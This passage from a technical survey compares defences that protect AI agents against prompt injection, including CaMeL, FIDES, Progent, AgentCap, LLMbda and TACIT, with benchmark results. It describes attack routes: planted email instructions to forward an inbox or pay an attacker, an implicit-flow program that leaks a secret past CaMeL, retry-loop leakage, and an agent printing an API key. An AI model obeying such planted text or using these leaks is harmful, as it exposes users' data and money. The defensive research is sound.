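A more thorough defence separates planning from reading. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Simon Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools, while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind and other institutions, the planning model writes a program from the user's request alone. For example, if a user asks her agent to email her accountant the amount of the plumber's latest invoice, the model writes the program without access to the invoice.

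1. The planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest message, extracts the amount, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. Extracting the amount requires a model that can read prose, so the interpreter passes the message to the quarantined model, which returns a number.
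4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The amount came from the plumber's email and the address from the user's contacts, and any value computed from them inherits both records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter uses these records to check the call against a policy. The policy might require, for example, that a recipient's address come from the user or her contacts.

If the plumber's message also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, that instruction may influence the quarantined model. But the program has no line that forwards the inbox, so the most the model can do is return a wrong amount. The accountant might still receive a false figure, a limit of isolation that Debenedetti and colleagues had already noted in 2024.

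Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on the list that Alice emailed, the planning model cannot write the program, because the steps are in text that it is not allowed to read. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that CaMeL affects how well the agent does its tasks and requires developers to change the agent's internal architecture. CaMeL's protection also depends on complete records of where values came from, and later researchers found gaps in those records.

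### Labels in an ordinary agent loop

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one action at a time. It labels every piece of data as "trusted" or "untrusted" and also records the set of people who may read it. Combined data inherits the restrictions of its parts, so if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

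The conversation has a label that combines the labels of everything the model has read. The system applies two rules before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted conversation. Data may go only to recipients allowed to read it.

In a plain loop, once the agent reads a single email from a stranger, the whole conversation becomes untrusted and the agent can no longer pay or send anything. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results outside the conversation and gives the model only a variable name for each, such as "#read_emails_0". The model can use a quarantined model to summarise that variable and the mail tool to send the summary, without reading the emails itself. The decision to send and the choice of recipient remain trusted, but the body of the message is untrusted.

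When the next step depends on what an email contains, for example whether it asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can answer only yes or no. This limits the attacker's influence on the plan to one bit. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests because few of the tasks needed it.

The formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference. It rules out copying a secret to someone not allowed to read it, but an observer might still infer something about the secret from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then call almost no tools with visible effects.

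They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs. An ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES without its two rules carried out 21, because the model could still open the hidden variables and read the attacker's text. With the rules, it carried out none. The percentages of user tasks completed without an attack were:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
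|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data lets the agent complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise block, except in travel, where the rules already allow most tools to run in an untrusted conversation. Part of the remaining loss in completed tasks came from the model. With OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with the rules on.

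The labels in this test were unusually good. AgentDojo doesn't provide labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator doesn't have a list of future attacks to work from. The zero result therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted could still succeed.

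### Rules for tools and arguments

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, checks each tool call against a list of rules without changing the agent itself. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

This lets Progent handle the kind of task that CaMeL could not plan in advance. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent finds that Alice wants a summary of recent mail posted to the user's Slack, so the policy model proposes rules for reading mail and posting messages. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address, which may lead the policy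 model to propose a rule allowing that as well.

A logic solver compares each proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, the system adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change needs approval. The attacker's rule would allow calls that the old policy did not, so it cannot take effect unnoticed. The useful rules for reading mail and posting to Slack also need approval, and the approver has to distinguish them from the attacker's rule.

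In the current version of their paper, Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten other scenarios, the share was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. They report that task success stayed about the same on both.

The main test approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore stopped nothing in that test, and the 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, while 2.5% succeeded when the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task. Only 6% of the proposed changes on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to answer.

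### Authority for a single call

In *AgentCap*, a preprint that only its own authors have tested, the agent has no standing permission to call a protected tool. For each call, the model names the tool, the arguments and a purpose. A policy engine outside the model then checks, among other things, that:

- the policy allows the tool for that purpose;
- the agent has already obtained permission for any steps that must come first;
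- protected arguments, such as a payee, have support in a trusted source and not only in untrusted text;
- the new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that action, resource and session. In the banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A separate gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the tool. The model supplies the stated purpose, so it isn't evidence of good intent, but it does stop the agent from using a token for a different purpose.

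Each refusal also lowers the agent's trust score by 30%. An agent that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27, at which point the system revokes all its tokens and isolates it.

The tests used AgentDojo's 949 pairs and 1,054 attacks from an older benchmark, InjecAgent. The policies came from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and the authors froze them before the runs. Each figure is a percentage from a single run:

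| Benchmark and model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Task success under attack, undefended | Task success under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 | 5.1 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 | 0.0 | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 | 8.6 | 74.1 | 62.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 65.4 |

Without an attack, the defence reduced task success by between 3.1 and 11.7 percentage points.

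The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o did so for three reasons. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy did not protect, or supplied a protected value through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. The last two are gaps in the policy. They were presumably still there when no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, since both models ran behind the same checks, but GPT-5.4 made no call that passed through them. Its perfect score was therefore partly due to the model's own behavior and could disappear with a different model or a better attack.

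*AgentCap* also reports a rerun of Progent on the same 949 pairs. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks without an attack and 59.6% under attack, compared with 78.4% and 74.9% for AgentCap. The paper attributes the gap to Progent's generated rules, which often accept only the argument values that the policy model predicted. These results conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that task success barely changed, but the team that built AgentCap ran the comparison.

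Results from separate papers are even harder to compare, because their baselines differ. Undefended GPT-4o carried out 47.7% of attacks in the original AgentDojo experiments, 39.9% in Shi and colleagues' experiments and 45.6% in *AgentCap*.

### Where the counts go wrong

An attack that AgentDojo scores as successful may have done no harm. With FIDES's rules switched on, the benchmark still reported three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues rejected all three after inspecting the runs. They found that the benchmark sometimes counts blocked tool calls, or harmless messages that the policy allows, as successes.

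The score can also miss real harm. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. It also compares AgentDojo's score with the calls that ran. With a Llama model on the Slack suite, the benchmark reported 10.5% attack success although no malicious call had run. But in nine workspace pairs, the agent deleted data on the attacker's orders and the score counted none of these deletions. In another case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in her request. The system enforced its written policy correctly, but the policy did not forbid this.

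Failed tasks need the same kind of sorting. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES did not complete with GPT-4o and found that the rules had blocked most of them as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. Other failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing two variable names. One task succeeded when it should have been blocked. The user had asked the agent to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent could not see the untrusted transaction descriptions, so it guessed from a large amount and changed the password. This broke no rule because the amounts were trusted data.

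Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, keeps these outcomes apart from the start. His system, described in a preprint, makes three checks before an action runs: whether each important field, such as a file path, comes from an authorised source; whether someone has authorised the exact effect, such as the precise change to a code repository; and whether the call may happen at this moment. All three approvals must refer to the same recorded action, so an attacker cannot reuse an approval for a different one. In 400 coding episodes, he observed no unauthorised effect, and the episodes ended as follows:

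| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| The system could not parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed effect had no authorisation | 61 |
| The authorised action ran but did not complete the task | 35 |

Only the 61 refusals could have resulted directly from the security checks. Reporting only the 58% success rate would have hidden this. Santos-Grueiro also ran 720 AgentDojo episodes, and 199 ended in safe completion. Those episodes cover six configurations, so 199 out of 720 is not a success rate for the finished system.

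The zero would mean little if the models had never tried anything forbidden. In a separate test, four open-weight models proposed 240 actions. Of those, 45 contained an unauthorised field and 16 were calls that nobody had authorised, but none of these unauthorised actions ran.

Newer models sometimes resist every attack in a test even without a defence, as two 2026 models did on 20 banking pairs in *aiAuthZ* (2026). Adding a strict list of known payees reduced task success without an attack from 100% to 80%, because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The list had no measured benefit on those 20 pairs, although it would still block a payment to a stranger if a better attack fooled the model.

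### What zero successes can establish

Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

With 1,000 runs and no successes, the true success rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The same formula gives an upper limit of 0.32% for GPT-5.4's 949 AgentDojo pairs and 14% for the 20 pairs in *aiAuthZ*.

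Even these limits are optimistic, because the runs are not independent. The 949 pairs reuse 97 user tasks and about 35 attacker goals, and a defence that stops one goal will probably stop it in most tasks. If all pairs with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the effective number of trials would be about 35 and the limit about 8%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who studies the defence can search for others. If one planted message in a million gets through, a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against one designed to beat it. When they picked the best of four wordings for each pair, attack success rose by about ten points. They also describe a way past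 the defence that removes unneeded tools. If the agent handles several tasks in one session, an attacker can plant an instruction to wait until a later task makes the right tool available.

FIDES's guarantee is proved for every text that a stranger could write, so it doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the text or how many attacks have been tried. Experiments are still well suited to finding mistakes in what the proof assumes is correct, such as the labels and the policy.

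*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an efficient test that inserts the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker completely controlled the model. The test can therefore reveal a weak policy even when the model is too cautious to make the call itself. The paper traces four cases to a combination of permissions that its own policy had failed to forbid.

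## Machine-checked proofs and type checks on where data can go

CaMeL and FIDES protect an agent only if their software passes labels on correctly in every case, and a benchmark with a few hundred attacks may miss a case that a programmer got wrong. A proof can cover every case, and software can check the proof. In 2026, researchers applied this idea to agents in two ways. One group designed a small language for writing agents and proved that data in it cannot lose its label unnoticed. Another uses an existing language's compiler to reject agent code that would send classified data out of the system.

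### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core of the program checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier steps or a short list of axioms. This checking is particularly useful for proofs about software, which often consist of hundreds of similar cases that a human reader might skim.

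Lean's core cannot check that a definition matches what people care about. If an engineer defines "secret" to cover passwords but forgets API keys, Lean will accept a correct proof that no secret leaks, even though API keys can still leak. People have to judge whether the specification, which consists of the definitions and assumptions, is right.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known precedent is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the innermost part of the system, which controls what every other program can reach). Programs on seL4 need a capability for each resource they use, as in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification describes. This rules out buffer overflows and similar faults. Security needed separate proofs,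 because a kernel could match its specification perfectly and still let every program read everything.

Sewell, Winwood and colleagues published a machine-checked proof about the seL4 kernel in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011). The system's designer writes a policy that states which components may affect which others. If the components' initial capabilities fit the policy, no component can acquire authority beyond it, and no kernel call changes memory that the policy does not let the caller change. The theorem treats two components as one if either can send capabilities to the other, so it gives no protection between an orchestrator and a worker that receives capabilities directly from the orchestrator.

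*seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) proves noninterference for the seL4 kernel. The proof covers systems divided into partitions that take turns on a fixed schedule.

These proofs rest on several assumptions:

- the processor works as its documentation describes;
- the kernel's assembly code and the code that starts the machine are correct;
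- the C compiler is correct, although later work removed this assumption for some processors by checking the compiled code itself;
- devices that can write directly to memory are either switched off or trustworthy;
- nobody learns secrets from timing, which the noninterference proof leaves out.

The kernel also cannot observe what happens inside a program. It can restrict a mail agent to a single network connection, but it cannot distinguish the user's request from a stranger's email once both are in the agent's memory. Keeping them apart requires tracking data within the agent.

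### LLMbda

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, do this with LLMbda, a programming language with so few constructs that they could prove theorems about all of it. Their work is a preprint. Besides ordinary functions and data, the language has these constructs:

- a prompt sends the model a message and runs its reply as code, which may be as simple as a single number;
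- "fork" gives one part of the program a copy of the conversation and discards the copy afterwards;
- "clear" empties the conversation;
- a label marks a value as untrusted, secret, both or neither;
- "assert" halts the run if a value has a label that the program does not allow at that point;
- "endorse" marks an untrusted value as trusted.

As in FIDES, labels spread from values to anything computed from them, and from messages to the whole conversation. The model's replies inherit the conversation's label, so if the model writes code after reading a stranger's email, everything the code computes is untrusted. The proofs hold regardless of what the code contains.

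Garby and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that has to send a meeting reminder. The latest email in the mailbox contains a planted request to send a cancellation instead. An agent that read the email in its main conversation sent the cancellation. A second agent, built like CaMeL, asked the model for a program before opening the mailbox. To find the sender's address, the program forked the conversation, cleared the copy and had the model extract the address from the email in that copy. The mail tool then asserted that the subject and body were trusted, and the assertion passed because the model had written both before the program opened the email.

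The agent sent the reminder. Text in the email could not have changed the reminder's subject or body, but a sentence planted there could have changed the recipient, because this tool's policy accepts an untrusted address.

The architectures of CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from reading. In LLMbda, a programmer builds this separation from "fork" and "clear". LLMbda's theorems also hold for agents with any other structure.

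### The assignment that does not run

Labels can fail to stop a leak in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose a customer's bank balance is secret, and an attacker wants to know whether it is above 10,000. A program that emails the attacker only if the balance is high would reveal this, so CaMeL blocks the email, because sending it depends on a test of secret data. The next program sends the same email by an indirect method, which Garby and colleagues trace to a 1974 paper by Fenton.

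```
1  tmp = True
2  rich = True
3  if balance > 10000: tmp = False
4  if tmp: rich = False
5  if rich: send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

Suppose the tracker labels a variable as secret whenever an assignment to it runs inside a branch that depends on a secret. The two possible runs are then:

| | Balance above 10,000 | Balance of 10,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Line 3 | sets tmp to False and labels it secret | does nothing |
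| Line 4 | does nothing, so rich stays public | sets rich to False; tmp is public, so rich stays public |
| Line 5 | sends the email | sends nothing |

In both runs, "rich" ends up equal to the answer the attacker wants and is not labelled secret. When the balance is high, the information gets out because line 4 did not change "rich", and a tracker that reacts only to assignments that run misses this. This is an implicit flow, in which data influences a value by determining which branch runs, without being copied. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so it lets this email through.

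LLMbda prevents such leaks by halting the run early. The conversation is the only thing an LLMbda program can change in place, and the interpreter blocks any branch that depends on a secret from adding a message to a public conversation. This rule would halt the program above at line 3 when the balance is high. When the balance is low, line 3 does nothing and the program finishes normally, so an attacker who can see whether it finished still learns one bit.

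Leaking one bit may be tolerable, but CaMeL's retry loop can leak more. When its interpreter blocks or fails an attempt, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter tries again, and nothing tracks the information that code receives from the failure. An attacker's program can test a different bit of the secret on each attempt until it has the whole secret. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

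Garby and colleagues also found a simpler fault in CaMeL, which treated untrusted text as trusted once it was inserted into a string template. None of these faults is obvious from benchmark scores, because AgentDojo's attacks don't test for them.

### The noninterference theorem

The theorem for LLMbda, like any noninterference theorem, compares two runs of a program. An observer at level m sees exactly the values labeled m or lower. Suppose the two runs start from situations that look identical to this observer but differ in something hidden. When the goal is to protect secrets, the hidden difference might be the bank balance. When the goal is to prevent prompt injection, the observer sees only trusted values, and the hidden difference is the text of the stranger's email. Informally, the theorem guarantees that the hidden difference cannot change what the observer sees at the end, except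 by stopping a run from finishing.

To state this exactly, let μ(q) be the probability that the first run finishes with the visible result q, and let ν(q) be the same probability for the second run. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish. The theorem guarantees that there are numbers ω(q) such that, for every q,

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q),

and the sum of all ω(q) is at most 1.

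The theorem is probabilistic because a language model samples its words, so the same start can lead to different results. It compares the probability of each result over all possible runs. If both programs always finish, μ and ν each add up to 1, so ω cannot be larger than either, and μ and ν must be equal. An observer then cannot learn anything about the hidden difference from the result, however many times the program runs.

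It is termination-insensitive because it ignores differences in whether a run finishes. Suppose the model picks heads or tails with equal probability. On heads, the program makes a forbidden move if the secret is "yes", and the interpreter halts it:

| | Heads | Tails | Does not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is "no" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Secret is "yes" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The theorem permits this program, since ω can be 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. But the secret clearly affects the results. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on how much it can do so. If D is half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all results, and d₁ and d₂ are the two runs' chances of not finishing, then

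D ≤ (d₁ + d₂)/2.

In the example, both sides are 1/4. A program that rarely halts early can therefore leak very little through its results.

The researchers first tried a definition that compared only the runs that finish, and found it incorrect. In the coin example, half of the runs that finish show heads if the secret is "no" and none do if it is "yes", so that definition would count halting as a leak of another kind. Lean could check proofs about either definition, but the researchers had to choose between them.

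The proof constructs an artificial third run that skips every computation as soon as its label rises above m and substitutes an empty value. This run is at least as likely as either real run to finish with any given visible result. It is also the same for both starts, because they differ only in what it skips. Its probabilities are the ω that the theorem requires.

### What the theorem leaves open

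The theorem covers only single runs. An operator who automatically restarts halted runs from outside the language would recreate the problem with CaMeL's retry loop. The theorem also doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might learn something from how long a run takes.

LLMbda's tools also exist inside the program. Sending an email, for example, adds an entry to a list that becomes visible outside the program only when the run ends. If messages went out one by one, an observer could see how far a run got before it halted and learn more than one bit from that. Garby and colleagues list their treatment of tools and data sources as a limitation.

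As with FIDES, an engineer must still label the data sources correctly, and must also put the right assertions in every sensitive tool.

LLMbda's proof comes unusually close to the software that runs. David and colleagues' Lean proof covers the reasoning behind their monitor but not whether a deployed system matches it. In LLMbda, the interpreter that calls the model is written in Lean, and another theorem shows that its results have exactly the probabilities that the noninterference theorem describes. This requires the model's replies to depend only on the current conversation. If the company that hosts the model let it remember earlier conversations, "clear" would no longer isolate anything. The proof also doesn't cover the code that makes the network request.

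### Endorsement

Strict tracking would make many ordinary tasks impossible. If a user asks an agent to reply to an email and put that email's category in the reply's subject line, the subject depends on untrusted text, so a mail tool that requires a trusted subject will reject it. "Endorse" lets the program relabel the category as trusted, at a point in the code that a reviewer can find.

The program should first restrict the category to a fixed list. If the list has n entries, an attacker who controls the email can influence the subject by at most log₂ n bits. With eight entries, the limit is three bits, which is enough to pick a misleading category but not to write a message. FIDES has a similar exception for small sets of answers, and LLMbda makes each use of such an exception explicit.

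A second version of the theorem shows that "endorse" cannot release secrets. Labels have independent parts for trust and secrecy, and "endorse" changes only the trust part. The secrecy guarantee holds whatever untrusted data the attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. But the guarantee that untrusted data cannot influence trusted values applies in full only to programs that never use "endorse".

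Code that the model writes in an untrusted conversation cannot endorse its own results as trusted, because the results inherit the conversation's label. If the model writes the code before reading anything untrusted, the code can endorse anything, and the basic language doesn't stop a model from carelessly endorsing everything.

### Results on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking suite. They needed a safe way to retry failed programs, because an error message may contain untrusted data, and any program the model writes after reading it is untrusted too. Randori lets the model test programs on a mock account, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. The model then writes a final program, which runs on the real account.

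With 16 user tasks, 9 attacks and 3 repetitions, each of three models faced 432 attacked runs. Only 2 of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. The researchers also reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Agent and model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Randori, Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0 | 63.4 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 | 59.5 |
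| CaMeL without checks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| CaMeL without checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| CaMeL with checks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaMeL with checks, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 | 41.5 |

Randori's task success is comparable to that of CaMeL without its checks, in that their 95% confidence intervals overlap. With only 16 different tasks, the intervals without an attack extend about 20 points in each direction, so a sizeable difference could go unnoticed. Under attack, the intervals for MiMo-v2.5 barely overlap, and CaMeL without checks scores higher. CaMeL's percentages under attack also exclude the many runs that failed to complete.

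The comparison with CaMeL's checks switched on is also not quite like for like, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and lets its model endorse data. Without endorsement, Randori's task success when not under attack fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. Randori's prompt also tells the model that the account is a simulation with no real money, which a bank could not truthfully tell its agent. Without that statement, models often refused to write payment code.

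The attack results are weak evidence that enforcing the labels improves security. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task never calls, so planning before reading is usually enough to stop the attack. Even without its checks, CaMeL resisted the attack in all but 5 of the 622 completed runs. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how much label enforcement adds, and the evidence for enforcement is the theorem.

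### Why two attacks succeeded

Both successful attacks were runs of the same pair of user task and attack, with GPT-5.2. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it. The attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent pays the attacker.

The mechanism worked as the theorem requires. The file was untrusted, and the payment tool required a trusted recipient. The task was impossible without endorsing the file's contents, so the model wrote a program that endorsed them before it had read the file. The attacker's account number then counted as trusted. The remaining guarantee concerns secrets, and the payment did not violate it because it disclosed none.

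Removing the model's endorsement permission blocks both the attack and the legitimate payment. To tell a genuine bill from a forged one, the agent would need evidence other than the file's label, such as the landlord's signature or the user's confirmation. CaMeL's developers found an attack of the same kind in their evaluation and placed it outside their threat model.

### Capture checking in Scala

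LLMbda checks labels while the program runs. A compiler can do some of this checking earlier and reject code that fails. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper from the Swiss university EPFL, uses Scala 3 for this. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala programs instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs.

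Compilers for languages like Scala give every piece of code a type, such as "a function from text to a number". Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds the capabilities that the code can use. If f is a capability for a file, a function that writes text to that file has the type

`String ->{f} Unit`

where "Unit" means that it returns nothing of interest. A function with the type `String -> Int` has no capabilities. It can turn text into a number, but cannot write a file, contact a server or print to the screen. Such a function is pure.

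TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called Classified. Agent code cannot take the data out. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's "map" operation, which applies the function to the data and wraps the result.

Suppose that "summary" is the classified summary of a contract. The compiler accepts this line, which computes its length:

```scala
summary.map(_.length)
```

The function needs no capability, and the result is a classified number. In one of the tests, an agent tried to print a secret key:

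```scala
githubKey.map { key => println(s"GitHub API Key: $key") }
```

Printing needs an output capability, so the function's type includes one. The compiler rejected the program because "map" accepts only functions without capabilities, and the key stayed in the wrapper.

The trick with the skipped assignment fails here too. It requires a function inside "map" to change a variable outside, which the compiler treats as an effect. The function can return the answer instead, but the answer stays inside the wrapper, so the rest of the program cannot use it to decide whether to send an email.

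The agent can still use wrapped data. It can send a classified document to a separate, trusted model, which returns a classified summary. If the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text on a private channel, while the agent receives only the word "Classified" and some asterisks. The model that writes the code can therefore be untrusted, or even controlled by an attacker.

The compiler also limits how long a capability lasts. An agent that needs files requests access to one folder for one block of code. The compiler rejects the block if it returns anything that still holds that access, such as a list of open files. This ensures before the code runs that no copy of the grant can outlast the block, whereas PORTICO withdraws a grant while the agent is running.

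These checks protect secrets and limit authority, but planted text can still influence what the agent does within that authority. If an agent may delete files in a folder, a program that deletes the wrong file there will still compile.

### Experiments with TACIT

Odersky and colleagues tested leaks in a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, which gave 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user was the attacker and asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model ran all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text:

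| | Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks with planted instructions (of 120) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks with a malicious user (of 11) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 99.2 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted instruction even without the wrapper, so its 120 wrapped trials cannot show that the wrapper protects against injection. The trials with a malicious user are more informative, especially for MiniMax, which leaked secrets in 8 of 11. The wrapper did not reduce task success in this test. Sonnet completed fewer tasks with plain text than with the wrapper, partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack and often ran out of time or turns.

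The researchers also ran TACIT on all four AgentDojo suites, using the same two models as CaMeL's evaluation. Many of the tools that could return planted text wrapped their results so that the agent's model could not read them. One attack succeeded in 1,926 trials. In that trial, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted its reviews, which contained the attacker's recommendation of another hotel. AgentDojo's scoring code found the other hotel's name and counted the attack as a success.

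Task success, in percent, varied more:

| | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Odersky and colleagues describe these results as comparable, which is fair for banking. But with o4-mini, TACIT's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on workspace tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks. The CaMeL figures come from the CaMeL paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gap.

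Writing Scala did not seem to be the obstacle. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with typed Scala programs than with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected at most 8% of their programs, and the models usually fixed these in one or two attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, MiniMax fixed 41.7% through TACIT and 43.3% with its usual tools.

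### What TACIT trusts

TACIT's trusted computing base leaves out the agent and the model that writes its code, but includes:

- the Scala 3 compiler, with capture checking and a "safe mode" that forbids type casts, reflection and other ways to hide a capability;
- the library through which agent code reaches files, programs and the network, which with its supporting code runs to about 1,000 lines;
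- any library code that a programmer has marked as safe by hand;
- the software that runs the compiled program;
- the model that processes classified data, which must not carry information from one request to the next.

The operator also has to declare which files are classified. If an agent has permission to start an outside program, the compiler cannot check what that program does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox. They also exclude leaks through timing and termination from the guarantee. For example, a function inside "map" could take longer when a secret begins with a certain letter, and an agent that measured the delay would learn something about the secret.

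The compiler is a large program, and its type rules can contain mistakes. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same university, describes a mistake in Scala's standard library. A construct called Try runs a piece of code and stores any exception (an error signal that interrupts the program) as an ordinary value. The library declared this value pure, although extracting its contents can raise the stored exception again and so use a capability that the type does not mention. The mistake involves capabilities for interrupting a program, not those for files or the network, but TACIT relies on Try to contain exceptions from agent code.

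Pham and colleagues correct the type by sorting capabilities into kinds, so that the result of Try keeps only the capabilities that control the program's flow. They prove in Lean that the extended rules are safe for a small core language that models capture checking. The proof does not cover the compiler's code. Odersky and colleagues have yet to prove that safe mode provides the properties TACIT depends on.

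## Proofs and verified policies checked before each action

TACIT's compiler must determine whether a program is safe without being given a proof, so it can enforce only rules that a compiler can decide automatically. A designer can instead require the untrusted side to prove that its action is safe, so that the trusted software only has to check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

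### Proof-carrying code

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked out this division of labour for computers that have to run programs from strangers. The method has four steps:

1. The code consumer, which is the system that will run the program, publishes a safety policy. The policy might state which memory a program may read.
2. The code producer derives a logical statement, the verification condition, from the program and the policy. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
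3. The producer proves the statement and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The consumer derives the statement again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If so, it runs the program without further checks.

Because the consumer derives the statement to be proved, the producer cannot substitute a proof of an easier one. If an attacker alters the program in transit, either the proof fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The consumer still has to trust its own policy and the software that derives the statement and checks the proof. The rules for checking proofs are simple enough that a basic implementation takes a couple of pages of code.

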